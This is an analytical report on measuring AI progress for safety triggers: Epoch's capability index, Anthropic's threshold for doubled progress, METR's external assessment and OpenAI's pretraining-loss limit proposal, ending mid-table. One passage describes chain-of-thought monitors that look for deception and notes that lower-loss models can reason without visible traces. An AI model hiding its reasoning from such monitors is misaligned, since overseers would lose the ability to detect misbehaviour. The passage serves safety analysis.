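The estimated speed-up also depends on the analysis. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, a ratio of about 2.3. A trigger set at a doubling in the rate of progress would have fired on 2.3 but not on 1.85 or 1.95, even though all three estimates come from largely the same history.

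There is little sign of another acceleration since then. Epoch AI's September trend line, fitted without GPT-6 Astra, reaches 166 points late that month. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166.

### How quickly the index could reveal an acceleration

Finding the 2024 break in data up to late 2025 is much easier than noticing it as it happens. To test how soon their method could detect a change, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve faster, and benchmarks that got steadily harder. They generated the models' benchmark scores, fitted two lines to the best models' estimated capabilities, and counted an acceleration as detected when the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

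With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all the models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

But the method raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. Suppose one observation period in ten contains a real doubling, and the method catches every one. In 100 periods it would raise 10 true alarms and 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further, which seems right, since an alarm this unreliable would be a poor reason to halt training automatically.

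The simulations also tested the method under fairly favorable conditions, with a single sharp break and a reliable supply of harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual and need other methods. This matters for policy because Anthropic uses an internal version of the index in its safety rules.

### A straight line and an exponential

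METR's time horizon appears to grow exponentially, while the ECI rises linearly, but the two measures are closely related. When Ho and colleagues used the ECI to predict the logarithm of the time horizon, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which matches METR's January 2026 estimate. The rule also works reasonably well for two models released later. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points more than Opus 4.5, and METR's corrected time horizon estimates for them, 12 hours and 4.9 hours, are 1.3 doublings apart.

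Sceptics argue that neither picture can show how fast AI is really improving. They point out that a rate of progress is meaningful only on an interval scale. Epoch AI calls its scale linear in this sense, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The sceptics next argue that the size of a point comes from the assumed logistic curve, not from the benchmark scores. This is a minor problem on its own, because they expect that most reasonable curves would give a similar overall trend if every benchmark used the same curve.

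They object more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all rise with capability in the same way. If the shapes can differ freely, the data establish only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

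Designers build benchmarks to separate the models of their time. If true progress slows down but new tests pick up ever smaller differences, each new model would still make a large gain in score, and the index could keep rising in a straight line. The slope α is supposed to correct for this, but it can do so reliably only if the shared curve is right. The sceptics calculate that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the newer tests also focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Some of the 2024 acceleration could therefore come from the change in tests.

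Time horizons may not provide independent confirmation, because METR uses the same logistic curve. METR's original suite also joined very short tasks to much longer ones, which the sceptics think could have produced a similar bend in the trend. They conclude that the index and the time horizon may show the same trend on different vertical axes, and that we can't tell from the data which axis is the true scale of capability.

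The choice of axis affects both how large an advance looks and how often a rate trigger fires. Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by about seven hours, which on that measure is more than all previous progress in AI combined. Measured in index points, Opus 4.6 was just behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out two months earlier. A rate trigger that fired whenever the hours gained per month doubled would fire every few months on an exponential trend. The same trigger in index points would never fire as long as the index rose in a straight line.

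The best reply is that a trigger doesn't need a true scale of capability. A time horizon is an estimate of how long a task takes people, and hours are real units whatever "capability" means. If 5 index points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a doubled rate of progress on the index means the time horizon doubles twice as often. A government can care about that without deciding whether a model is "really" twice as capable. The spline study of METR's data also gives some independent support to the assumption that equal steps in the logarithm of time are equal steps in difficulty, finding it mostly sound outside one range of short tasks.

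This reply makes a good case for using the index, but it doesn't rule out a bend caused by new benchmarks. One way to check is to recalculate the index using only benchmarks that existed before each model's release and see whether the 2024 acceleration remains. Future triggers should, as far as possible, use the same benchmarks before and after a suspected acceleration. The argument matters less for a level trigger because it depends mainly on the order of the models.

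### One number for several skills

Even the order of the models can depend on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both makes it count twice, even though the models haven't changed. This matters because models can be better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

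An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Greg Burnham, which Ho and colleagues cite, used principal component analysis to look for patterns like this. The method first finds the combination of scores that best separates the models, then the combination that best separates them in a way unrelated to the first. The first component was close to general capability. The second was high for models strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Claude models typically had this profile.

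The profile has already changed, since Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems. But differences between skills remain. To measure them, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from the benchmarks in one field. Jaeho Lee gives these scores for two leading models:

| Model | General | Software engineering |
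|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads overall and holds the mathematics record, with 170. Astra would meet a trigger of 165 on the general index, while Fable 5.1 would meet it on software engineering. The gaps are small compared with the usual uncertainty, so either ranking could be wrong, but the choice of field clearly affects which model meets the trigger.

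Epoch AI scales the separate indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which limits their use for rate triggers. These indices can reveal a sudden jump in one field, but they can't show that mathematics has improved faster than programming over several years. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to make a cybersecurity version. Crossing a threshold on the general index would therefore be only indirect evidence of hacking ability.

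Using a single score is much more of a problem when comparing AI with people. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups, so an index score for "human level" would depend heavily on which tests the index included.

Researchers outside Epoch AI have tried to solve this with four abilities per test-taker instead of one. They included nine groups of people, ranging from average members of the public to committees of experts, and named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. Their results from August 2026 differ widely between the four:

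| Ability | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long tasks ("agentic capabilities") | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody has run the latest models on the most relevant tests |

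The result for science partly reflects how much these tests reward broad recall. On one set of chemistry questions, human specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but this doesn't mean the model could do twice as much chemistry research. On abstract puzzles, the researchers' trend reaches human expert level in spring 2027. A trigger for "expert-level AI" could therefore have fired already or still be months away, depending on which ability is tested.

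The four-ability version predicted missing scores far better than a single number did, but it is harder to estimate. The researchers had to infer four abilities from an average of only about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by months and others by years.

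Their model also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable for predicting average scores, but a dangerous project might need several abilities at once, such as scientific knowledge and the persistence to carry out a long plan. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires every ability, but the calculation didn't converge.

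## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold based on the rate of AI progress, and the main public evidence on whether that threshold has been reached comes from a measure related to the ECI. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists several dangerous capabilities and the company's plan for each. One is the automation of AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive much sooner.

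### The condition and its consequences

Anthropic can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen, in each case without significant help from AI.
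- It is plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic clarifies this threshold in two footnotes. An "extended" rate must have lasted at least three model generations. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would bring in two. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each used to grow threefold a year, their combined gain was ninefold, and a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

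The policy refers only to "AI aggregate capabilities". It doesn't name an index or specify whether the comparison is with Anthropic's own earlier models or with the whole industry's. Anthropic determines when the threshold is met, so no published score can trigger it without the company's agreement.

At this threshold, Anthropic would pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outside testers it pays. The plan doesn't include a pause. Anthropic also recommends that all developers at this stage make a strong argument that even state-backed teams couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to this alone. A separate appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

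The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is external review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers models past the threshold and omits important evidence, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic would ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

### From Mythos Preview to the August risk report

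Anthropic measures its progress with the AECI, which applies the ECI's method to a mix of public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026, Anthropic used the AECI to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the linear trend of earlier Claude models.

The estimated acceleration depended on where the trend line bent. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends heavily on two models released two months apart.

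A short calculation shows why so few models aren't enough. If n models are evenly spread over T years and each score has a standard error of σ, the standard error of the slope is

(σ / T) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a σ of about 2 points. If the AECI is equally noisy and the old rate was exactly 15.5 points a year, the errors are:

| Models after the bend | Period | Standard error of the new slope | Standard error of the acceleration |
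|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 17 points a year | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 points a year | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1 year | 2.2 points a year | 0.14 |
| 16 | 2 years | 0.8 points a year | 0.05 |

It takes about a year of frequent releases to distinguish a doubled rate of progress from a 50% increase. By then, if the rate has doubled, the company has made two years of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's wording partly allows for this delay, because the company can act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

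In April Anthropic concluded that human researchers had produced the gains. It had interviewed the people involved but said the details were too sensitive to publish. In an informal poll with 130 responses, staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line, which made a one-off jump look more likely than a lasting change.

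Both steps of that calculation are open to doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold figure to mean that the company would be just as happy if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It considers a speed-up of that size very unlikely. METR had already criticised the use of surveys in Anthropic's February risk report and pointed out that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

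By August, Anthropic was close to its updated threshold for AI research, which its new *Risk Report* (2026) discusses. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

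Anthropic's central estimate was 1.97, just under its threshold of 2, and no method in use could distinguish the two. "Not yet twice as fast" was a fair summary of that estimate, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

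### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held around 15 interviews. It adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

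METR had unusually broad access. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models and wasn't offered them. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

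METR's main analysis found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newer trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. That implies the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which put these models on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old speed. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to argue. An earlier Anthropic estimate, in the system card for one of its Haiku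 models, was about 1.7.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices matter at least as much:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope after it | 1.63 |
| dprkay's fit with the steeper slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

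METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The two fits by dprkay are an amateur's reworking of a published chart, but they show that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration also matches the data well.

Most of METR's range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This makes the sceptics' complaint about the ECI a practical problem, because a rate trigger needs points of constant size and the size depends on these assumptions.

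Anthropic's footnote about doubling avoids part of this problem. If time horizons used to double every six months, they grew fourfold in one year and 16-fold in two, so a doubled rate means growing 16-fold in one year. This is true whether someone measures progress in hours, doublings or any other unit that keeps the models in the same order. But applying the definition requires knowing what two more years at the old rate would have produced, which nobody can observe once progress has sped up. Someone has to extend the old trend, which again means choosing a scale on which to draw the line.

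METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. How far this applies to open-ended work is uncertain.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

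METR's independence is therefore a major reason to believe the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. However, METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticising their redactions.

### How METR judged the cause

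A steeper line shows that progress has sped up but not why, so METR had to rely on interviews, internal records and its own judgement to identify the causes. It was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR calls this figure a guess with substantial uncertainty.

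One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

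One way to check the 80% is to work out how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress, as Cotra (2026) does step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. In the policy's example, an 81-fold gain with the usual threefold growth in computing power requires a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

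Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Tripling that rate therefore takes nine times as much work. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In Anthropic's October polls, staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is surprisingly close to her estimate.

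But the match depends on the square root. Anthropic's April calculation, in which a doubling took an uplift of about 40, implies that extra work counts for much less. The table below applies both assumptions to the policy's example, without Cotra's adjustment for easy ideas running out:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Overall progress, with Cotra's assumption | Overall progress, with Anthropic's April assumption |
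|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 40 times | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |

The 12-fold poll result could therefore mean that AI has more than doubled the rate of progress or raised it by about half. The poll is also weak evidence because people voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel.

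The estimate based on code output is firmer but lower. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree. In the table, doubling output raises overall progress by only 10% to 20%.

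### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that METR found progress to be about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, which is what the policy describes.

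Her claim about the cause is better supported than her claim about the speed. The policy requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's 80% figure meets that requirement even if the true share is far lower.

The requirement on speed is stricter than it looks because the policy uses the fastest extended rate as its baseline. METR compared the past year with the average rate over the previous 19 months, and warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's fastest rate over three model generations had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration. A company could also raise its threshold without changing its policy by finding a faster period in its past.

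Even with METR's baseline, the gap between 1.9 and 2 is only about 1.5 points on the AECI over a year. Two unreleased models on METR's chart each share a date with a public model but differ from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay infers that each pair consists of two versions of the same underlying model. If so, whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in October could depend on which version it tested.

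So the published numbers can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. It would still be sensible for the company to act as if it had, because the response is mainly security work, monitoring and outside review, which would do little harm if they came a few months early. METR's assessment has already given Anthropic practice at the review. This would be harder to justify if the policy required a halt to training, because a false alarm would then be very expensive.

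### A late arrival of reasoning training

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenges METR's account of the cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards). The industry's highest score on the public ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's models showed an acceleration of about the same size only in late 2025, and it is visible in the public scores without any internal models.

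Each company seems to have doubled its speed only once. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, the industry's record should now be rising about four times as fast as it did before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration at the time, because they weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation for the bend in Anthropic's trend, which is that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

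This is partly consistent with METR's findings. METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It is confident that total training compute hadn't accelerated, but that alone doesn't rule out a shift of compute from pretraining to reasoning. The disagreement is about what has sustained the faster pace during 2026. METR credits AI, but its reasons are redacted. OpenAI's steeper trend stayed roughly straight long after the bend, which suggests that AI help may not be necessary to sustain a faster pace.

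On the other hand, two bends of similar size may have different causes. The public scores are noisy, and nostalgebraist has few models per company. Better tools also take time to produce better models. dprkay expects algorithmic advances in pretraining to take longer to show up than those in later training, perhaps three to six months. Models that became useful to researchers in late 2025 or early 2026 would then have had their main effect only in the second half of 2026. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of the year and reached 2 only recently.

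### What data would separate the explanations

The two accounts make different predictions:

| Evidence | If AI is speeding up research | If reasoning training arrived late |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trend in 2027 | Gets steeper as its models improve | Stays near its present slope |
| OpenAI's trend | Bends a second time | Stays near its slope since 2024 |
| Where the gains are | In pretraining as well as later training | Mostly in tasks with answers a computer can check |
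| Timing of the bend | Some months after staff get much better tools | When spending on reasoning training rises |

OpenAI is the most useful comparison, because it has already had its reasoning speed-up and its researchers also use powerful coding agents. Its record so far slightly supports nostalgebraist's view, since GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was almost exactly on the existing trend line.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, draws a similar lesson from data that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and lines of code per person about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing a similar speedup.

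The flat line for experiments is weaker evidence against faster progress than it appears. Experiments need computing power, so their number may stay level even if AI helps people choose better ones. Better experiments would still speed up progress, though less than the growth in code suggests. The flat line does count against any estimate that treats eight times as much code as eight times as much research.

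Public scores could help date the bend in Anthropic's trend. Epoch AI fits separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Doing the same for one company at a time would show whether Anthropic's bend coincides with its first heavily trained reasoning models, although with so few releases the date would be uncertain by months.

Anthropic has the best evidence. Comparing its records of compute spent on reasoning training with the date of each model would directly test nostalgebraist's explanation, and its estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether pretraining had sped up too. METR saw measurements of both kinds of training. Anthropic could also randomly choose research projects to go without its newest model for a few weeks, then compare their progress with that of the other projects. This experiment would measure AI's contribution to individual projects much better than a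 poll, but it would not measure the effect of combining their results in one new model.

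## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures relevant to this dispute, showing how much its models had gained from pretraining alone. They came with a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI developers agree on a level of pretraining loss that none of them will go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

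### How loss and perplexity work

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it gives a probability to everything that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text the model hasn't seen, and averages the results:

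loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so some people call the loss "log-perplexity". The loss is also called cross-entropy.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

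Measuring loss doesn't require anyone to write tasks, time experts or judge answers, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Loss also doesn't saturate as an exam does, because a model that gives the right token a 60% chance is still measurably better than one that gives it 50%. Loss is very precise because every token adds a little information. If the scores of single tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0015, which is less than four days of progress at the pace of OpenAI's recent models. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error is larger, but even four times as much would be only two weeks. One standard error on the Epoch Capabilities Index is about seven weeks of progress.

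However, loss has a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If programmers call a variable "count" half the time and "total" the other half, no model can do better than 50% on that token, and it will contribute an average of at least 0.69 to the loss. In general:

loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's avoidable error

Loss therefore has a floor somewhere above zero, but nobody knows where, so a given drop in loss could be a modest advance or a large one. If the floor on OpenAI's text is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes about a sixth.

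### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of their training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, lists some of the resulting values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The middle columns below are calculated from the formula, and the probability is a geometric mean.

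| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | 45% or more | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
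| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% | Unknown |

A rise from 37% to 47% per token compounds over the length of a passage. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the exact text about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

Pachocki argues that the intelligence of these models comes from prediction, and that the other techniques mostly make use of it. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store likely text in fewer bits. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 1.1 bits per token. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to learn much about what the program is for, and nobody has to choose in advance which abilities it should learn. Loss is therefore attractive as a trigger mainly because it might give warning of a capability that nobody has thought to test.

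Pachocki's main example is mathematics. According to KIberblick, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that methods for aligning and monitoring models would advance as quickly.

The warning is vague, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People filled in the last column of the table after they had seen what the models could do.

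### A sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, since February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimated these rates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, by fitting two connected lines to the published models. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months at the faster rate, compared with around three years at the slower one.

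The bend in pretraining is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at OpenAI, because a late start on reasoning training can't explain it. Larger training runs could also have caused the bend. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the computing power used to train them, which would help to separate the two explanations.

The chart may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token would understate the progress made since GPT-4. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

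Even if the bend is real, its timing is surprising because it doesn't match Epoch AI's index. Progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. In 2026, when the loss began to fall seven times as fast, the index stayed close to its existing trend. OpenAI's own models went from 153 points with GPT-5.2 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in under ten months, which is only slightly faster than usual. A trigger set to fire when the rate of progress doubles would have fired about two years apart on the two measures. Perhaps pretraining became the main source of gains just as the gains from later training slowed. Or perhaps a unit of loss doesn't correspond to a constant amount of capability, in which case a rate trigger shouldn't use loss.

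### Common limits

Pachocki wants a level trigger. In the key paragraph, reproduced in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he calls for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next. He says to expect "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but the paragraph doesn't set the first limit there or anywhere else.

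The only milestone the proposal suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor (usually another AI) reads it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. This works only if the model needs to write down its dangerous thoughts. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without visible reasoning. Loss is therefore more directly linked to a safety problem than most measures of general capability are, because the limit would apply to roughly the property that makes this monitoring fail.

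It is less clear how anyone would know the milestone had been reached. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that no one knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If so, developers would either stay at the limit indefinitely or exceed it based on weak evidence.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders also called for limits but did not propose a number. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want laboratories to agree on limits for superintelligence and to have safeguards in place before each step up. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get "relative to people". Loss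 is an awkward scale for setting such a limit because people don't state a probability for every possible next token, so there is no obvious human score to measure from.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

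One drawback of pretraining loss is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. To show how much it misses, Kaplan compared several models' loss with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his figures. The last column adds scores from Epoch AI's public index, with 90% intervals.

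| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

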